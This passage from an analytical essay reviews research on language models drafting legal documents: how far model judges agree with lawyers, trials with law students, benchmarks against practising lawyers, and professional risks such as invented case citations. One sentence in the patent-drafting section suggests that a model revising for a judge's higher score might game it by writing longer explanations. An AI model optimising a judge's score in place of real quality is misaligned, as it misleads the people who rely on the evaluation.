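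The rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly found a serious defect 5% of the time on each of the nine dimensions, independently, it would mark 37% of sound clauses as seriously defective (1 − 0.95⁹). Averaging the scores would reduce the effect of most of those errors. Narayanan and Singh argue that averaging would hide serious defects, but they do not rescore the clauses with averages to show how often.

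Reliable judging therefore matters more here than in most tests. Three language models scored each clause and then ranked one another's assessments anonymously, and the top-ranked assessment became the final one. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had also written some of the clauses, though its clauses had the largest share of serious defects. Narayanan and Singh planned for humans to review about a tenth of the output, but they leave studies of agreement between raters to future work.

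### How often model judges agree with lawyers

The researchers behind *PLawBench* did measure agreement. Three legal experts graded a sample of responses, and the researchers compared their scores with those of three possible model judges. The other two tasks were analysing a case and asking a client the right follow-up questions in a consultation:

| Task | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-Max | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
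| Drafting | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Case analysis | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Consultation | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The best judge for drafting reached a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.81 for case analysis and 0.86 for consultation. Individual experts' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.84 to 0.88, although these figures are somewhat inflated because the average included each expert's own score. The gap between tasks may not be real, because the drafting check used only 20 documents. With so few, a correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9.

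The judge's instructions may have lowered its agreement on drafting. As printed, they tell the judge to generate a legal document and ask it to score one only in the last line.

A good overall correlation can also hide disagreement about the law. Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, compared a model judge with a professional patent attorney on 22 matched pairs of scores for patent drafts. Both used a scale from 1 to 10:

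| Quality | Correlation | Judge's average minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Explanation of the invention | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness to file | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resistance to patent office objections | 0.04 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.85 |

The overall correlation of 0.72 matches that of the judge chosen for *PLawBench*, but most of it comes from the scores for the figures and the explanation. The scores for the strength of the claims had almost no correlation. They were usually close, differing by 0.32 on average, so part of the reason may be that the drafts' claims were too similar for anyone to rank reliably. This does not explain the result for patent office objections, where the judge's scores were consistently too high and did not usefully separate better drafts from worse ones. The judge was also compared with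 only one attorney, and another might have scored the drafts differently.

Koike-Akino and colleagues also used the judge's comments to guide revisions. After four rounds, the judge's score for a fast version of GPT-5.6 rose from 5.43 to 6.71, while the same model without the comments reached 6.33. The researchers warn that this does not show the patents improved by a professional's standards. If the judge assesses patent claims poorly, a model revising for a higher score might mostly learn to write longer explanations.

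Results elsewhere are mixed too. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and found that a model's grades differed substantially from those of human assessors. In the *BriefMe* paper, by contrast, Woo and colleagues concluded that their model judge was more reliable than their experts. A qualified member of the team scored the ratings that the model and the experts had given to suggested headings for legal briefs, and gave the model's ratings 4.9 out of 5 and the experts' between 3.1 and 4.3. The conclusion depends heavily on that one reviewer, who also co-wrote the paper.

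Drafting may not be the hardest legal task for a model to judge. Enguehard and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.37 for the relevance of answers about contracts, well below the figures for pleadings. But correlations from different tests are hard to compare, because they tend to be lower when most of the texts are similar in quality.

### Better scoring and the growth in research

Su and colleagues make the most direct case for explanation 3. They say the lack of standard benchmarks and automatic scoring "significantly hinders progress" in generating judgments, because researchers had to rely on experts to assess the results, which was too slow on a large scale. They consider this a bigger obstacle than the other one they name, general-purpose models' lack of legal knowledge. Lee's decision to test GPT models on classification also supports explanation 3.

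Better scoring methods mostly came after the growth in research, which suggests that poor scoring was not the main obstacle. The growth that Hartung and colleagues reported took place between 2022 and 2024. *PatentEval*, an early check of automatic scores against people's judgments of generated patent text, appeared in June 2024. *JuDGE* followed in 2025, and *PLawBench* and the risk-based scoring of clauses followed in 2026.

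Using language models as judges is a partial exception. Koike-Akino and colleagues trace the practice to general NLP research from 2023, so some of the researchers who took up drafting that year could have used it. But they were using the same kind of model to write the drafts. General-purpose language models made both drafting and judging easier at about the same time, so better scoring looks more like another result of better models than a separate cause of the growth.

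Legal summarisation is a second test, because it had much the same scoring problem. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025), about 95% of papers proposing a method reported ROUGE scores, even though earlier research had shown that ROUGE does not measure legal content precisely. Expert review was expensive there as well. For *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), three experts assessed only 35 summaries, covering five documents.

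Researchers had therefore published many papers on summarisation without solving the problem. They did have the advantage that courts and publishers often provide summaries that can serve as references. If scoring were the main constraint, this should have helped summarisation grow faster than drafting, but Hartung and colleagues found that drafting grew faster after 2022. Before then, both were much less common than classification, as expected under explanation 3.

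Researchers still use the older scores. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists ROUGE-L and BERTScore as common measures for generated legal text and notes that expert-written rubrics are difficult to apply at scale. Drafting research has grown largely despite poor scoring methods.

Poor scoring did sometimes hold researchers back. An unreliable score matters more when models are weak, because researchers have to detect small improvements between bad drafts. By 2023, general-purpose models wrote visibly better contracts than their predecessors, and researchers didn't need a precise score to decide that drafting was worth studying. Before then, a researcher choosing between a classifier with a clear F1 score and a clause generator with a doubtful BLEU score had a good reason to pick the classifier. Drafting research was still possible,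 because researchers could afford small human evaluations, as Ye and colleagues showed in 2018, but poor scoring made it slower and less convincing.

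## Trials with lawyers and use in legal practice

Companies that sell software to lawyers can try out a drafting tool without a benchmark, because customers soon tell them whether the drafts are good. But the companies have to protect confidential documents, and their customers are personally liable for mistakes. According to explanation 6, the consequences of errors and lawyers' professional duties held back drafting. If so, lawyers should have been slow to draft with language models even after the models could write well.

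### What companies did with GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, in 2020. That August, *GPT-3 and Prospects for Legal Applications* (Hudek, 2020) explained why Kira Systems, a maker of contract review software, did not plan to adopt it soon. Hudek saw some potential for contract drafting if a person supervised the output and the model had suitable training data. The main objection was privacy. Kira could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's servers, so clients' contracts would have had to leave Kira's systems. Many clients were also legally required to delete data after a project, and a model trained on their contracts might later reproduce parts of them.

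Hudek also had doubts about the quality of GPT-3's output. The model's training data did not include private contracts, and it was unclear whether it included those companies file with the SEC. GPT-3 seemed to do best on material it had more or less memorised, so it might fail on anything unusual.

The privacy objection supports explanation 6, but it applies to contract review as much as to drafting, and Kira was already reviewing clients' contracts. For review, a company could run BERT on its own computers, whereas the strongest model for writing was available only from OpenAI. Confidentiality therefore put drafting at a disadvantage from 2020, but only for those who had private documents to protect and were not satisfied with GPT-2 or BART.

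Axdraft, a New York company, sold software that drafted contracts from templates and questionnaires. Artificial Lawyer's *Axdraft Doc Automation + CLM Platform Taps GPT-3* (2020) describes three features that Axdraft's staff built with GPT-3 at a hackathon. One rewrote clauses in plain English, one extracted data from documents to fill in templates, and one labelled documents to make them easier to search. None wrote new contract terms. Axdraft used a strong generative model mainly for extraction and classification, and continued to draft contracts from templates. This slightly supports explanation 5, that templates already served routine drafting.

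Lexion, whose researchers had earlier trained BERT on private contracts, released a drafting tool built on GPT-3. Legal IT Insider's *US CLM vendor Lexion unveils GPT-3 based contract drafting tool* (2022) dates the launch to 20 December, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. A lawyer working in Microsoft Word could ask the tool to write a clause, such as one that stopped the other party from using the client's name and logo. Some customers had tested it before the launch, so Lexion had probably begun work before ChatGPT appeared. Its chief executive, Gaurav Oberoi, told Legal IT Insider that a draft might be as good as a junior attorney's, "including the possibility of being a little bit off", and that a lawyer still had to review it.

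Kira and Lexion responded differently to risk. Kira kept its clients' documents away from GPT-3, and Lexion made the lawyer responsible for checking the output. None of the accounts above measures how well GPT-3 drafted.

### Two trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of whether a language model helps people do legal work. In the summer of 2023, 59 students at the University of Minnesota Law School completed four tasks after about two hours of video training on GPT-4. One randomly chosen group used GPT-4 to write a complaint and a contract, and the other used it to write a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. Each group did its other two tasks without AI.

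The contract was between a homeowner and a house painter. Students received the main terms and had to write it in plain English on no more than two pages. For the complaint, they received the legal elements of each claim and did not have to do any research. The researchers told them to stop when they would be comfortable giving the work to a supervising attorney, bearing in mind that the client wanted to keep the fee down. The professors then graded the work without knowing who had used GPT-4:

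| Task | Grade without GPT-4 (out of 4) | Grade with GPT-4 | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 |
| Employee handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 |

Students worked faster with GPT-4 on every task. They saved the most time, 32%, on the contract, which was also the only task where their grades improved by a statistically significant amount. The gain was about two-thirds of the difference between a B and a B+. Its p-value of 0.006 is low enough to remain significant after a standard correction for testing four tasks.

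Weaker students benefited most. Without GPT-4, a student who scored one point higher than another on a different task could expect to score 0.56 points higher on the contract. With GPT-4, the expected difference fell to 0.19 points. GPT-4 saved fast and slow workers about the same amount of time.

The trial was small, and the students recorded their own time and did all the tasks in the same order. Choi and colleagues think the results almost certainly understate how much time AI could save, since lawyers would have better tools and more practice with them. But an experienced lawyer may already have a good precedent for a simple contract, in which case AI would save less time.

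The trial also produced a set of contracts that different people had written from the same instructions, which drafting researchers had lacked. The students who finished each received $300 for all four tasks, a total of $17,700. This is another sign that researchers could have afforded to commission a small test set.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools on 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan: OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which searches legal sources and bases its answers on what it finds. Each student did six tasks, two with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two without AI, according to the Michigan law school's magazine, Law Quadrangle (2025). The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, gives the dates as October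 and early November 2024. Law professors were to grade the work from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the main results from an earlier version of the paper. Both o1-preview and Vincent AI improved quality on four of the six tasks, by 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent AI. Both also saved time on five tasks, by 12% to 28% for o1-preview and 14% to 37% for Vincent AI. But neither improved the quality of the only contract in the trial, a non-disclosure agreement.

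The trials had different results for contracts. GPT-4 clearly improved the painter's contract, but stronger tools did not improve the non-disclosure agreement. Simonson and colleagues found that non-disclosure agreements are highly repetitive, so students may have written good ones without help. Each trial included only one contract, so the results could also depend on the particular assignment or on how strictly the professor graded it.

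The productivity figures are harder to interpret. The journal version gives gains of 50% to 130% on five tasks, while the earlier version gave ranges of 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. A 37% cut in time raises output per hour by only 59%:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.37) = 1.59

Even combined with a 15% gain in quality, the largest for Vincent AI, this comes to 83%. The higher figures probably come from how the researchers averaged individual students' results, so the separate figures for time and quality are a better guide.

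Work done with o1-preview contained 11 pieces of invented material, and work done with Vincent AI contained three. If every student finished, each tool was used for 254 assignments, so there was about one invention per 23 assignments with o1-preview and one per 85 with Vincent AI. An invented case is more serious in legal practice than in a student assignment, because a lawyer can lose a client over it.

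### Lawyers and models on the same tasks

Both trials tested people using AI. Other researchers compared AI working alone with people, but the comparison did not always include drafting. Legal Tech Monitor's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports on a test that compared four legal AI products with a control group of lawyers. Of the test's seven tasks, only redlining (marking changes to a contract) came close to drafting. The others included summarising documents and answering questions about them.

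Anna Guo and colleagues at LegalBenchmarks.ai tested drafting directly (LawNext, *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study*, 2025). They gave 30 drafting tasks from practising attorneys to 13 AI tools and to in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. A draft counted as reliable if it was factually accurate and legally adequate. The lawyers' drafts were reliable 56.7% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for the AI tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 73.3%, and the best lawyer reached 70%.

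The best tool produced 22 reliable drafts across 30 tasks (73.3%), one more than the best lawyer (70%). The study covered 450 drafts, or 15 per task. If every tool did every task, lawyers wrote only two of the drafts for each, which is a small sample of the profession. The safer conclusion is that an average tool did about as well as an average lawyer on junior to mid-level work. The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task, while the tools took seconds.

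The lawyers and the tools made different mistakes. One task called for a 10% penalty, and every tool got the figure right while one lawyer wrote 9%. Another task required combining a template, a term sheet and some emails, and only a lawyer copied the company's full details from a screenshot. Lawyers were also better at working out what the client wanted and at giving the other side no more than necessary.

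In tasks with high legal risk, 83% of drafts from specialised legal tools and 55% from general-purpose tools came with an explicit warning, while the lawyers gave none. Guo and colleagues say the lawyers missed the risks entirely. They may have, but a lawyer asked only for a clause might have raised the problem separately with the client.

Other comparisons used different kinds of judges:

- In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, evaluators gave their highest scores for consumer complaints to Claude 3 and the human experts. Claude followed the formal requirements well but sometimes missed the context and emotional side of a case.
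- Koike-Akino and colleagues had models draft patents from ten scientific reports, and a model judge scored most of their set-ups above a skilled human drafter. The models' lead was largest on figures and on explaining the invention. The same judge had scored these far more generously than a patent attorney did, so this is poor evidence that the models drafted better.
- In *Large language models in cryptocurrency securities cases*, mock jurors read complaints by ChatGPT and by lawyers. They found the case proven 84% of the time, regardless of who had written the complaint. With so few cases failing, the test could hardly have detected a difference in quality.

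The models in all these comparisons except the patent study are now more than a year old. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) gives newer results from a benchmark by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. The benchmark tests complex legal work in general, not just drafting. The best result met every criterion on about 7% of tasks in May 2026 and 25% in October. In June, the best model working without extra software met about 83% of the individual criteria.

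These figures are compatible because one miss is enough to fail a task. If a model had an independent 83% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all ten on a task only 16% of the time (0.83¹⁰). A draft that meets eight of ten criteria may still save a lawyer a lot of time, but someone has to find the two it missed.

In Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, Julian Nyarko thinks current models are fairly good at writing agreements and that the harder question is what kind of contract people want from them. *Contractual Deepfakes* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that whether a model can generate a contract depends on what counts as a contract, how good a first draft has to be and what resources are available. Someone who will accept a collection of common provisions is much easier to satisfy than someone who needs the provisions to fit a particular deal.

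### Contracts and legislation

Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, argue that models draft private documents better than legislation. They think models with further legal training can produce impressive documents, especially in private law, but that commercially available models still have limited ability to draft statutes. Their example is a ban on carrying guns in public that GPT-4 wrote in February 2024 from a request of two short sentences, which they found too generic.

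The statute looks professional but would work badly. It defines a firearm as a device designed to expel a projectile by an explosive, compressed gas, "or any other mechanism", which would include a bow and a toy dart gun. It lets the courts choose between fines and imprisonment but sets no maximum for either. It also lets an unnamed authority exempt any activity it considers safe.

This is weak evidence for a difference between statutes and contracts. GPT-4 had no information about the country, its existing gun laws or what the legislature wanted to achieve. A contract written from such a short request would probably be generic too, and Rabanos and Spaić did not ask for one. Their argument is still plausible because, as Voermans had pointed out, a statute involves political choices that its drafter may not find in other texts. But only a test with equally detailed instructions for both kinds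 of document could show that models are worse at legislation, and the model they used is now old.

Some politicians have used ChatGPT to draft legislation. In November 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire law the council had adopted, from a 49-word prompt. He had kept this quiet because he thought the council would otherwise have refused to vote on the law. In Massachusetts, state senator Barry Finegold used ChatGPT to help write a bill regulating AI. The bill included a statement that ChatGPT had helped write it and that any mistakes were the fault of the human authors.

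### How many lawyers draft with AI

Surveys show that lawyers took up AI quickly, but few surveys measure its use in drafting. The American Bar Association found that 30% of attorneys reported AI use in their offices in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier (foggd, *From Frustration to Fluency*). *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) cites a 2023 survey for the European Legal Tech Association that put weekly use of generative AI at 44%. This figure may be so much higher because people who answer a legal technology association's survey are probably keener on technology than most lawyers.

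In *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here's What We Learned* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the training company Factor reports on its survey of 200 legal professionals. More than 80% of teams had broad access to AI tools, but fewer than a third of respondents were very confident about using them for legal work. Factor has an interest in finding a lack of confidence because it sells training, though the gap between access and confidence is large.

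*AI Reshapes Contract Drafting for Legal Teams* (Coleman, 2026) cites the closest figure for drafting, from a 2026 Thomson Reuters report which found that 49% of legal professionals consider contract drafting a core use of generative AI. Some of them may not draft contracts with AI themselves, so the share of lawyers who regularly draft with AI is uncertain, although it is clearly no longer small.

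Court records avoid the problems of surveys, at least for people who represent themselves. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examines civil complaints in US federal courts that did not use a standard form. Since generative AI became widely available, a net 13.9% of these complaints have shown signs of AI drafting. The method detects only visible traces in the wording, so it misses people who used AI just for ideas or light editing. Complaints from first-time filers were especially likely to show these signs. More people took part in formal litigation, but they did not get better results.

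Clients and people without a lawyer have no professional duties limiting their use of AI. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Tempts Big Law Despite AI Accuracy, Privacy Worries* (2023) describes a client who used ChatGPT to write a subscription agreement and sent it to attorney Bianca Lindau to touch up. The draft used terms inconsistently and was vague about who could access the subscription. Lindau rewrote it from scratch because that was easier than fixing it.

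### Invented cases and the duty to check

The best-known failure of AI drafting also dates from 2023. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer in New York used ChatGPT to help write a brief and did not check the cases it cited. The judge found that six of them appeared to be bogus. Fagan (2025) recounts in *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* that the lawyer said he had thought ChatGPT was a new kind of search engine. The court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

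The judge punished a failure to check ChatGPT's output but did not forbid lawyers to use it. Professional bodies took a similar position. The State Bar of California's guidance of November 2023, quoted by Choi and colleagues, requires a lawyer to "critically review, validate, and correct" both the input and the output of a generative AI tool. A Florida Bar article had warned that March that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of work done with a chatbot. Lexion's chief executive had described a similar division of labour between lawyer and software when he launched the company's drafting tool.

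Contracts seldom cite cases, so invented cases are mainly a danger in briefs and pleadings. The risks in a contract are mistakes like the missing exception for fraud, which look like ordinary drafting errors and can't be caught by looking up a citation. *Artificial Incompetence* (2026), a law review note on contracts, lists four challenges for AI: accuracy, the demands of the legal profession, contract law principles, and fairness to different kinds of client.

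Confidentiality can be a harder problem than accuracy. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) warns that case details may lose attorney-client privilege once a lawyer submits them to a commercial model, and a court could then order their disclosure. Checking the draft carefully would not prevent this, so a public defender's office has to use a model that keeps the information private or leave the details out.

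### Did risk hold drafting back?

Lawyers already had duties of competence and confidentiality before ChatGPT, and no one relaxed them when it appeared. AI use in American law offices still nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, despite the warning from *Mata v. Avianca* during that period. Professional duty was therefore not enough to keep lawyers away from capable models. The difference was that the models now wrote better, which favours explanation 1.

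Errors still mattered, because lawyers have to find and correct them. AI saves a lawyer time only if:

time to instruct the model + time to check the draft + time to correct it < time to write it by hand

In the Minnesota trial, students took about 48 minutes to draft and check the contract with AI and 70 minutes without it. Another 22 minutes of checking would have erased the saving. For Lindau, correcting the client's agreement would have taken more work than writing a new one. A weaker model makes both checking and correcting slower, so for adoption, explanation 6 is partly a consequence of explanation 1.

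Many lawyers are also less demanding than explanation 6 suggests. Guo and colleagues surveyed 72 lawyers who already used AI for legal work. Only 6% required perfect accuracy, and 55% were comfortable with less than 90%. One of the German attorneys interviewed for the Munich research wanted more than 98%, but the two groups are hard to compare because lawyers with high standards may not have started using AI. When Guo and colleagues asked the lawyers in their survey what would make them use AI more, 35% chose easier checking and 21% chose greater accuracy.

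Risk did affect some research. The public defenders' office behind *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* first tried NotebookLM, a tool that answers questions from documents the user supplies. Experienced defenders gave it 100 queries, and 66% of its answers had problems, such as missing a legal nuance. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* lists these problems and concerns about confidentiality among its reasons for working on search instead of generation. Explanation 6 predicts this, but it happened after ChatGPT's release and in an office with real clients.

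Most academic researchers had no clients, so in 2019 they could generate a termination clause from public contracts, find that it was wrong and publish the result without harming anyone. The risk of harm did not stop them from predicting court decisions and criminal charges for years, although a biased prediction could do at least as much damage as a bad clause. Lawyers' professional duties probably affected academic research mostly by keeping clients' instructions and lawyers' drafts out of research data.
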